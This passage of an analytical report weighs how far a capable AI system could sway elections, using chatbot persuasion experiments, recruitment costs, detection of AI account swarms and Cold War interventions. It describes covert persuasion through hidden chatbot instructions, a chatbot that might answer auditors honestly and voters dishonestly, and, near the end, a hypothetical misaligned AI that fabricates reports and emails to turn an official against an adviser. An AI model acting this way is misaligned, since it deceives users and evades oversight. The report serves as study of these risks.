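| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect could easily be zero on the yes-or-no question, which was framed as a referendum vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. It was probably real but tiny on the more sensitive attitude scale. The researchers also asked one question about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the experiment. They detected no effect in any of them and saw no sign that the effect was growing.

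### How much of the gap is due to exposure

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income at some point. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the covert group. The researchers estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken eleven more weeks.

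If the covert instruction affected only the 60 percent who encountered the subject, its average effect on them was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60), which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The researchers use a stricter definition of exposure, counting only conversations in which the chatbot made a real argument for its assigned side, because it sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly doing so. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead gives an estimate of 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.136.

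Both calculations assume that the instruction changed opinions only among people who were exposed. That could be wrong if, for instance, it also slanted the chatbot's answers about welfare or automation without naming basic income. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people counted as unexposed, and the effect of exposure would be even smaller.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The open conversation was between ten and eleven times as effective as the covert instruction. Exposing everyone would have roughly doubled the covert effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as strong.

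The messages account for part of the remaining difference. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert sentences were also asides in a conversation about something else, so the user had little reason to think about them or raise objections for the chatbot to answer.

Timing may matter too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but many people in the covert group had last encountered the subject days or weeks before they were surveyed. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.14 standard deviations per exposed person, about two-fifths of the open effect. The researchers looked at this subgroup only after seeing the results, and its members may differ from other users,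 so the figure is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the fading seen in other chatbot experiments. The open conversation's 21-point effect would probably have faded as well. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have measured this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

The researchers also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The effect was no larger in the more exposed third, but this is weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter, because the difference in exposure was only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation added the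 same amount, one more would add about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little to detect in groups of this size.

### Whether covert persuasion has to be weak

One result from Velez and colleagues suggests that an AI company could have a meaningful effect by persuading people covertly, although they conclude that it would have to do so openly. In July, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For each participant, they randomly chose whether the chatbot's hidden instructions were to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

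The one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income and almost half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect. The chatbot was instructed never to disclose its aim. The comparison with basic income is loose, because the topic was different and the researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work fairly well when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. In the main experiment, the chatbot had the harder task of working an argument into conversations about other things.

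A less cautious operator could also push harder. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained models to be persuasive, but the researchers here changed only the chatbot's instructions. Both of their AI models were capable of much more persuasion. In a separate test, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose instead.

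But pushing harder would make the effort easier to notice. Even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and made them a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, when they were paid for their conversations. Participants also knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. When the researchers generated more openly persuasive replies to the same messages, a model trained to predict users' preferences scored those replies lower.

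Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Basic income is an unfamiliar policy, and experiments have shifted opinions of well-known candidates much less. Few people would have ten conversations a week with a new chatbot without being paid, and the researchers adjusted the home page to create openings for persuasion. The experiment covered only one policy and one chatbot for eight weeks, so it can't show what years of use would do.

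### How often people bring up politics

If covert persuasion works best when the user has already raised the subject, its reach depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots, and they seldom do. Participants had 202,521 conversations during the eight weeks, and 1,501 of them were about the 2026 midterm elections. That is fewer than one for every two participants, even though the experiment ended only five weeks before the vote.

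Larger collections of conversations show much the same thing, with figures that depend on what counts as politics.

| Conversations | What counts as political | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US users of Claude, April and May 2026 | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| US users of Claude, late September 2026 | Elections and voting | 0.51% |
| US users of Claude, late September 2026 | Requests for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |
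| US users of Claude, late September 2026 | Politics, public policy and social issues | 5.75% |
| 4.3 million public conversations, 2023 to 2025 | Anything involving government or public power | 3.9% |

The spring figure comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data released by Anthropic. Politics was about as common a subject as home furnishing, and only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May. The September figures are also Anthropic's, and Velez and colleagues cite them as evidence that openings for persuasion are rare.

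The last row comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which defines political requests broadly enough to include, for example, help with a complaint to a government agency. Most of the political requests were for information, drafting or help with documents, and few users expressed an opinion. The conversations come from people who agreed to share them, so they may not be typical.

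A small share of conversations can still involve many voters. If someone has hundreds of chatbot conversations a year, a single one about the ballot gives the chatbot a chance to influence their vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about half of American adults use chatbots, and describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Several voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage.

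Persuasion should be easiest in races where voters know little about the candidates. Velez and colleagues point out that users who bring up politics probably follow it more closely than most, and that such people are especially hard to persuade. That is probably true of their choice for president or senator, but even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates for county council.

### What it costs to start a conversation

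A campaign or foreign government that doesn't control a popular chatbot has to find people willing to talk to its own chatbot. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so. They used the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance.

For the first step, recruiting people, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. They got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the AI. For the second step, persuading them, they used their own survey experiments, in which chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive and the effect on support for a policy was still roughly five percentage points after a month. If each conversation has a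 5 percent chance of changing a vote, one persuaded voter costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated votes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Facebook and Instagram ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, same kind of ads with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |
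| Unskippable YouTube ads | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 a month |

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that the YouTube ads would have only 1 percent of the effect measured in the survey experiment, since people pay less attention in real life. That was the lowest estimate from their twelve experts. The median estimate, 14 percent, would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbots, although they noticed that people recruited through the advertisements seemed less engaged than the survey participants. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

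These results are better evidence about scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The estimate of 57,000 votes assumes that half of all American adults would see the advertisement and respond at the same rate. If every voter in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had seen it in 2016, about 124,000 would have had a conversation and about 6,000 would have changed their vote, while Clinton needed about 39,000 of Trump's voters to switch. Even 6,000 is probably too high, because it assumes that a candidate is as easy to argue against as a policy.

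Later work has changed these 2025 figures only a little. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in a journal in 2026 puts the cost at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, still compared with $100 for traditional methods. But newer AI models are more persuasive. A chatbot raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 points in the 2025 study, while newer models raised it by 20.3 points in the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $31 and $47.

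But the 2026 experiment also used paid survey participants, so it provides no evidence that better models make people more willing to start a conversation. Someone deciding whether to click on an advertisement has not yet heard the chatbot's arguments. An operator could pay people more to talk, but each vote would cost more, and paying many voters to discuss politics would be hard to keep secret.

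### A small effect on many people

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a general case for paying more attention to reach because, although both matter, reach varies far more than persuasiveness. A very popular post may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but the most persuasive messages are rarely close to a hundred times as persuasive as the average.

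The experiment on basic income fits this argument only partly. Among its participants, differences in exposure accounted for a factor of two and differences in the strength of the message for a factor of about five. A passing remark and a sustained conversation both count as exposure, but they differ much more than two versions of an advertisement. Outside the experiment, though, reach varies enormously. Chen and colleagues' advertisements produced a few dozen conversations each, while companies with popular chatbots already have millions of users and don't need to recruit anyone.

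A one-point effect across an audience that large could matter in a close election, but it would add less than one point to a candidate's vote share. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. In an election, it would push everyone towards the same candidate, whom about half of them might already support. Suppose that half of all voters used the chatbot and half of those initially opposed its candidate. A one-point effect on that quarter of the electorate would shift the vote share by a quarter of a point and the margin by half a point. That would have been enough to reverse the 2016 result in Michigan, but not in Wisconsin. Given the experiment's interval, the shift in vote share could range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. These figures don't allow for candidates being harder to argue against than basic income.

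## Which limits would bind a capable AI system

A quarter of a point is far less than the three points that a superpower's help added on average. To match a superpower, an AI system would have to overcome most of the limits that held earlier interveners back. Greater capability would help a great deal with some and very little with others.

### Persuasion and exposure

The superpowers rarely got to argue with voters one at a time. They paid for posters, radio spots and party workers, which reached many people and changed few minds. A chatbot can give a long, well-informed argument to anyone who will talk to it, so what matters is how many people would have to. Rearranging the formula for vote share gives:

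share of voters exposed = desired shift / (effect on each person × fraction of the effect that lasts)

For a shift of three points, the shares are as follows.

| Effect just after the conversation | If all of it lasts | If two-fifths lasts | If one-seventh lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points (basic income) | 14% | 36% | 100% |
| 10 points (candidates in Canada and Poland) | 30% | 75% | Impossible |
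| 4 points (Harris or Trump) | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |

In the 2025 experiments on British policies, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about one-seventh remained after five to ten months. "Impossible" means the campaign would need to talk to more voters than there are. It could talk to the same people again, but there is little evidence on how much repeated conversations increase the effect.

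Even these shares are too low for a real election, because a conversation can gain a vote only from someone who wasn't already going to support the candidate. If half the electorate already supports the candidate, a campaign that would have to reach 14 percent of all voters would have to reach 29 percent of the other half. If the lasting effect is four points, the chatbot could talk to every voter who opposed its candidate and still gain only two points of the total vote.

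The 21-point figure is a poor guide to how people choose candidates. Voters can't just follow their party on basic income because, as Velez and colleagues point out, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. The researchers also counted a neutral answer as a vote against the payment, so a supporter who merely became unsure counted as a changed vote. In a presidential election, an unsure Democrat will usually still vote for the Democrat. The researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election. For a race between well-known candidates, four points is a better starting estimate, though the effect in a referendum on an obscure question might be closer to 21.

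A more capable chatbot would mainly increase the effect of each conversation. If it doubled the lasting effect on candidate choice to eight points, a three-point shift would still require conversations with 38 percent of voters. Chen and colleagues tested a paid advertisement, and fewer than one in a hundred people who saw it went on to have a real conversation. That rate may be high because a university placed the advertisement, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

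A popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit an audience, but it still needs a relevant topic to come up. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration and 0.04 percent were about abortion. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would, on average, bring up immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years. Money and work came up in 4.5 percent of conversations, so a chatbot that was covertly trying to persuade people would have many more chances to discuss the economy.

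This limit may weaken as voters ask AI more questions. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information through an AI summary in a search engine, which people can see without agreeing to a conversation. But these summaries are short, so their effect may be closer to that of the passing remarks about basic income than to that of a full argument. Only 1 percent of those surveyed called AI their most credible source of election information.

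In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon expects the limit to hold. He argues that attention is scarce, that people generally distrust political messages, and that they will discount chatbot claims they disagree with, as they already discount politicians and news media they dislike. His argument is strong for presidential races but weaker for minor local ones.

A capable system might also find ways to get attention without conversation. The campaign for Georgescu in Romania reached millions of strangers with short videos. But the formats that spread most easily contain the least argument, and the long exchanges that change opinions most require the viewer's cooperation. In some countries, low internet use also limits reach. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 36 percent of people in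 the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed. AI accounts would reach most people there only indirectly, through the journalists, teachers and religious leaders who are online and pass on what they read.

A randomised trial in a real election would settle much of this. A campaign could offer a chatbot to voters in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official results with those of the other precincts. If the candidate gained more than a point across everyone in the chosen precincts, including those who ignored the offer, exposure would be a much weaker limit than it now appears. (A system that aimed at a few officials would avoid the problem of exposure altogether, but elections provide no record of how well that works.)

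### Local partners and legitimacy

Great powers needed a willing local partner, and both sides often kept the help secret for fear of backlash. In several studies since then, researchers have asked voters how they react to foreign help.

*Taking Sides in Other People's Elections* (Corstange and Marinov, 2012) describes a survey experiment, run after Lebanon's 2009 election, that tested two kinds of foreign message. When the outside power took a side, supporters of that side wanted closer relations with that power and opponents wanted more distant ones. Opinions became more moderate when it merely supported a fair election. The experiment measured attitudes to the foreign country, so it doesn't show whether the favoured side would have lost votes.

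*The legitimacy of foreign intervention in elections* (Shulman and Bloom, 2012) uses survey data to study Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, in which most Ukrainians thought the West preferred Viktor Yushchenko and Russia preferred Viktor Yanukovych. Average Ukrainians seemed to find the Western efforts unwelcome and Russia's less alienating. The paper explains the difference with theories of nationalism and cites a 2008 poll in which 70 percent of Ukrainians did not identify as European. Voters may therefore object less to an outsider who seems culturally close. But Yushchenko won the rerun, so a candidate can win despite unwelcome foreign help. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, people's existing loyalties may also explain some of their answers.

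The most detailed results come from the United States. *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which 2,948 adults read about a future presidential election where China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out or helped the winner. When the country stayed out, 5 percent disapproved of its behaviour.

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (percentage points) |
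|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and threatened consequences if that candidate lost | 52 |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread false information | 81 |
| Hacked voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

People objected to true information from a foreign country almost as much as to lies, and to money as much as to hacking. But their reaction depended on whom the country helped. Among Democrats, disapproval rose by 53 points when the country endorsed a Republican and by 26 points when it endorsed a Democrat. Republicans showed a similar double standard.

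Voters who disapprove of China may still support a candidate who seeks foreign help. *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* summarises experiments from 2023 in which the same researchers tested whether voters would abandon such a candidate. Even when they knew for certain that their party's candidate had asked a foreign country for help, 73 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans still preferred that candidate. Some of the rest would have preferred the other candidate anyway. Those who deserted because of the request were moderates and some members of the candidate's own party, and the researchers think there are enough of them to decide a close election.

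These experiments suggest that backlash is a modest limit and that an AI system could avoid much of it. Voters punished a candidate less when it was unclear what had happened, and covert operations are designed to create that uncertainty. Voters also punished candidates less for requests to allies such as Canada than for requests to China or Russia.

An AI system that passed as a local would avoid the backlash that comes with being labelled foreign, but it might not be more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots claim to be human and others admit to being AI, and found no difference in their effect on opinions, either immediately or five weeks later. They did not test a false nationality, but their result suggests that it may not make a chatbot much more persuasive either.

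Recruiting real partners is harder. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt describes how Russia recruited freelance journalists in 2020 who did not know who they were working for, and paid prominent American influencers in 2024. A capable AI system could plausibly find such people, write to them and negotiate fees without meeting them. A party leader is likely to be more careful. Eduardo Frei's representatives went to the American embassy because they knew who could pay. A serious candidate today would also want to know who was offering help and what they expected in return.

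Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before fully autonomous ones. In their view, people would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI would supply scale, translation and variety. This fits the Russian front in Latin America, which employed real researchers even though it had ChatGPT. So an AI system may need fewer partners than the CIA did but still need some.

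An AI system working for a domestic side would not need the partner that a foreign operator needs, because a party already has candidates, volunteers and a name on the ballot. Xinhua cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. But ordinary campaigning is then a better reference class than foreign intervention, and Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of campaigning on candidate choice in American general elections was zero.

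The clearest sign that AI had removed the need for partners would be an exposed operation in which AI built a working party organisation, with real volunteers and candidates, before any politician agreed to cooperate. If AI campaigns repeatedly drew large audiences but few votes wherever they lacked a party, that would suggest partners were still necessary.

### Detection

Cold War operations usually became known because someone talked or a state opened its files. An AI-run operation needs fewer people, so fewer might defect or boast. Detection would depend more on what its accounts do in public.

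*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science* in 2026, is the best-known account of this problem. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. The fear is that thousands of accounts run by such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a majority view, which might influence people who would ignore any single argument. The paper describes most of these harms as conditional, and in late 2026 Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

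Investigators find coordinated accounts mainly by looking for behaviour too similar to be coincidence. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on deceptive behaviour online, explains that an account that looks normal by itself may look suspicious next to others that behave the same way. Better AI makes the similarities less obvious. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on testing detection methods in a simulated version of Telegram, cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate against a simulated network of AI accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests of such detectors overstate their accuracy, and recommends training them on past elections and testing them on current ones.

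Larger operations are easier to expose, however. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a revealing mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 percent with 100 accounts and more than 99 percent with 5,000. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes, but its accounts might all share the same flaw, so investigators who found it in one account could find the rest. Large operations also give investigators more material to compare and more real people to interview.

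False alarms are the obstacle for investigators. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that memes and viral trends, like coordinated campaigns, make many people act alike at the same time. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 groups of accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine groups. It will flag 999 genuine groups along with the 90 fake ones, so only about one flagged group in twelve is fake. A platform that removed every flagged group just before an election would silence many real voters.

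Showing that accounts are coordinated also doesn't show who controls them. Identifying the operator usually takes payment records, server data or a witness, which take time to collect. Romania's prosecutor general blamed Russia ten months after the vote. Researchers were faster with the fake video about James Talarico, linking it to the Russian group Storm-1516 before election day. But the group had tried almost the same trick against another Democrat in 2024, and a new operator would have no such history. Even then, more than 850,000 people had viewed the video before X suspended the account that posted it, and early voting in Texas had begun.

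A covert change to a popular chatbot would be easier to find in one respect. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect subtler changes by regularly asking chatbots the same questions. They add that a company pushing users towards one party across many subjects would give auditors more chances to notice. But an audit could fail if the chatbot could distinguish auditors from ordinary voters and gave dishonest answers only to the voters.

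Detection restrains an intervener only if it has consequences. Voters may learn the truth too late to act on it, and they may not want their government to retaliate strongly. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) found that Americans rejected military responses to foreign interference, even when the interference targeted their own party. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues treat detection as a way to make operations more costly and more likely to fail, rather than as complete protection.

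Defenders could learn more about detection from blind tests, in which a trusted team runs a known number of AI accounts on a closed copy of a social network and others try to find them in the time a campaign lasts. Historical evidence will take longer, but if leaks in the 2030s reveal large AI operations from the 2020s that everyone missed, then detection was a weaker limit than it seemed.

### Material resources

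Past interveners could offer aid or threaten to withdraw it, as the United States did in Italy in 1948. There is some evidence in Levin's data that such acts work better than help with campaigning, so a system that can offer only words would probably shift the vote by less than three points.

Intelligence doesn't make a promise credible, because voters have to believe that whoever makes the promise controls what is on offer and will withhold it if they vote the wrong way. An AI system acting alone might obtain money, but it has no visas, loans or territory to offer. If it worked for a state, it could draw on whatever that state has, but it would then be helping an ordinary intervener plan better.

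An AI company falls somewhere in between. It could promise to build data centres in a country, or threaten to withdraw services that hospitals and businesses had come to depend on. Such a threat could one day resemble a threat to stop aid, which is the strongest reason to think the limit might loosen. But the company would have to make the threat publicly for voters to respond, which invites backlash, and it would lose its customers if it carried the threat out. AI companies have so far preferred to influence politics by other means. According to Xinhua, they spent millions of dollars on lobbying before the midterms to block laws they opposed.

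Germany's February 2025 election shows that fame and ownership of a platform may achieve little. Elon Musk, who owns X, campaigned openly for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) found that the AfD did better than other German parties on X, largely because of exchanges between Musk and the party's leader, Alice Weidel. But many of the accounts that increased its reach used English. *Elon Musk’s star power fails to help far-right AfD win German election* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that the party did no better than expected before Musk's endorsement.

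Patrycja Tepper, an analyst at Poland's Western Institute, cites a YouGov survey in an interview with Majmurek. In the survey, 74 percent of Germans viewed Musk's involvement negatively, while 70 percent of AfD voters viewed him positively. Tomz and Weeks found the same partisan split in the United States. The German evidence comes from only one election, and the AfD might have done worse without Musk.

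Money is a less serious obstacle than getting voters' attention. At the $48 to $74 per persuaded voter that Chen and colleagues estimated, changing the votes of 3 percent of the people who voted in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 would cost between $20 million and $31 million, which a rich owner could easily afford. But the advertisements they tested would have won only about 6,000 of the 420,000 votes needed in those states, because so few people wanted to talk. More money would help only if it bought voters' attention or offered them something they wanted.

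Publicly tying an investment or a service to an election result would be a clear test of an AI company's leverage. If polls then moved several points towards the company's preferred side and stayed there, it would have the kind of leverage that only states have had so far.

### Rival AI campaigns

Levin's three-point average leaves out elections in which both superpowers intervened, so it describes help that the other side's sponsor did not answer. In a future election, both sides will probably have capable AI. If their campaigns reach the same voters equally often and are equally persuasive, they cancel out:

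net shift = (side A's exposure × side A's effect) − (side B's exposure × side B's effect)

The leading models may be similar enough for this to happen. In the 2026 comparison of chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 moved opinion by almost the same amount, about 20 points, when each had the instructions that worked better for it. Even the AI that beat elite debaters was only about a third more effective than they were after coaching. A side with the second-best model may therefore not be far behind.

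An advantage in exposure is harder to offset. Suppose side A reaches 20 percent of voters, side B reaches 5 percent, and each moves the voters it reaches by four points. Side A gains 0.8 points overall and side B gains 0.2, for a net shift of 0.6. If side B made its system twice as persuasive, it would still lose by 0.4 points, and it would need a system four times as persuasive to break even. Owning a popular chatbot or social network could therefore matter more than having the best model.

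Campaigns already compete for this kind of exposure. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to shape them, while the right-wing Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. If both sides do this equally well, neither gains much. A small party or local candidate without such help could still lose out.

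Secrecy and timing can also keep rivals' efforts from cancelling out. A campaign can't answer an argument if it doesn't know voters are hearing it, and it has no time to answer one that arrives the night before the election. This gives a covert operator an advantage even if both sides have the same AI.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that well-meaning AI accounts can't simply neutralise malicious ones, because outrage spreads more easily than civil argument and honest campaigners won't use deception or impersonation. The point about outrage is plausible for social media. In conversations, lying seems to be less of an advantage, since inventing information did not make chatbots more persuasive. An honest campaign may therefore compete well in conversations but get less attention on social media.

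Competition could also limit what a foreign sponsor gets for its help. According to Political Science Now's summary of work by Bubeck and Marinov, local allies change their policies to suit a foreign sponsor, but are least likely to do so when equally powerful states back opposing sides. Two such states using AI might spend heavily, cancel out each other's effect on the vote and win few concessions.

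In the chatbot experiments by Lin, Hackenburg, Velez and their colleagues, participants heard from only one side. Another experiment could have the same voters talk to chatbots for both candidates, with one chatbot better or available more often than the other, to measure how much of the effect remains when the two sides compete.

### Small effects in many elections

The superpowers intervened in foreign elections about twice a year between 1946 and 2000. Each operation needed officials, money and a partner, so they saved their efforts for the ones that mattered to them. An AI system could run many campaigns at once, in many languages, and wouldn't need a large effect in any of them.

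Suppose an operator intervenes in 200 two-candidate elections with winning margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, and the operator's candidate is behind in half of them. If each intervention moves half a point of vote share from the rival to the operator's candidate, the margin changes by one point. One election in twenty has a margin of less than one point, and the operator's candidate is behind in half of those, so the chance of changing the result in any given election is 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5 percent.

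A half-point effect gives an operator a poor chance of changing the result of one particular election. Across 200 elections, however, the operator can expect to change five results, and the chance of changing at least one is more than 99 percent. A quarter-point effect would still change two or three results on average. If the operator used polls to pick 200 elections with margins below five points, a half-point effect would change about twenty.

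The operator can't know in advance which results will change, and some may change in the wrong direction. If the average effect is half a point but individual effects have a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier illustration for superpowers, the operator would turn about fifteen defeats into victories and about ten victories into defeats, still a net gain of five. This strategy suits someone with a general aim, such as winning more seats in a legislature or more friendly governments on one issue, much better than someone who wants to control a particular country.

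These figures depend on the average effect staying positive, which Levin's data leave in doubt for covert help. They also depend on the campaigns staying hidden or exposure not mattering. If each campaign had a 5 percent chance of exposure, someone would almost certainly uncover at least one of the 200, and investigators could then look for the same methods elsewhere. Opponents would also learn from each campaign. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would therefore have reason to run fewer campaigns.

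No single election could reveal an effect this small, but researchers could compare the results of many close elections with the polls taken beforehand. It would be a warning sign if candidates who favoured one country or company beat their polls by half a point on average, while similar candidates in places that AI campaigns couldn't easily reach did not. If individual polls were off by about three points and their errors were independent, it would take roughly 150 elections to begin to distinguish an average gap of half a point from chance.

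The table below gives a judgement on how far each limit would bind a capable AI system.

| Limit | How far it binds | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Strongly, unless the operator controls a popular service | Recruitment by advertisement; eight-week field experiment | Fairly high |
| Persuasion | Strongly for famous candidates, less for obscure choices | Survey experiments in several countries | Moderate |
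| Local partners | Partly; AI can replace advice and staff more easily than a party | Historical cases; recent operations | Low |
| Backlash | Weakly if the help is hidden or domestic | Survey experiments, mostly American | Moderate |
| Detection | More for large operations than small ones, and often too late | Exposed operations; simulations | Low |
| Material resources | Strongly without a state or a powerful owner | Cold War averages and cases | Moderate |
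| Opponents | Strongly when both sides have similar reach | Similar scores of leading models; arithmetic | Low |
| Number of elections | Less than it bound the superpowers | Arithmetic only | Low |

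## Political influence outside the election record

These limits all apply to an outsider trying to change voters' minds. The main objection to using foreign election interference as a guide is that an AI system may be in a very different position. Officials may rely on it for advice, some people may treat it as a friend, and millions may get much of their information through it. It could use these roles to influence policy between elections or help someone take power without winning an election.

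### Advice that officials learn to trust

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that AI could manipulate officials. It is about systems far beyond today's, which do all remote work better than people and make AI research a hundred times faster. The author assumes that such a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it aims to make officials believe particular falsehoods.

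In the main example, an AI system tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. The system has often been right before. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the system reports that the adviser is disloyal. An AI-fabricated think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and some of the angry emails from constituents are fake. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the system supplies only weak arguments. The accusation seems to come from several sources, but they all lead back to the same AI.

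The system doesn't need to be especially persuasive to do this. The politician believes it because trusting it has worked well before, and because rivals who trust their AI will work faster than anyone who stops to check. The author doubts that AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks slightly surprising falsehoods would be enough.

The author points out that governments are already adopting AI, in reply to the objection that they will do so too slowly for this to matter. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The US government was also recruiting about 1,000 specialists to speed up its use of AI. These examples are good evidence that adoption won't be slow, but weaker evidence of influence, because a staff member who has AI summarise a bill may still form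 an independent opinion of it.

Another objection is that people are stubborn, especially when a claim threatens their interests. The author answers that AI could affect most of what shapes belief, including what colleagues think, how often someone hears a claim and which evidence they see. It could also present a request to an official as good for their constituents or re-election.

The persuasion experiments support this answer only in part. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, took the contest between AI and expert human persuaders as proof that AI can "decisively" out-persuade people. But the participants had little at stake, and an average shift of 13 points doesn't mean that AI could get a particular person to make a specific decision. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States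 and India. AI's success at manipulating people in one area, such as investment, did not predict its success in another, such as health. Results from voters may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI could influence officials.

An AI adviser would also avoid the problem that made covert persuasion so weak in the eight-week experiment. The chatbot there had to wait for a relevant subject to come up, whereas officials would ask an adviser about the decisions it was trying to influence. The argument depends on what happens after an AI system has given someone months of good advice, which none of the experiments tested.

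The last objection is that someone will catch the lies. The author doubts this, noting how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. An AI system that filters an official's information could also leave out the correction. A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it had a reason to and access to the evidence.

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes how British police banned Israeli football fans from a match, relying partly on an earlier visit by their team that AI had invented. People caught the error and the police chief lost his job, but only after the match. The invented visit was easy to check, but an accusation of disloyalty may not be.

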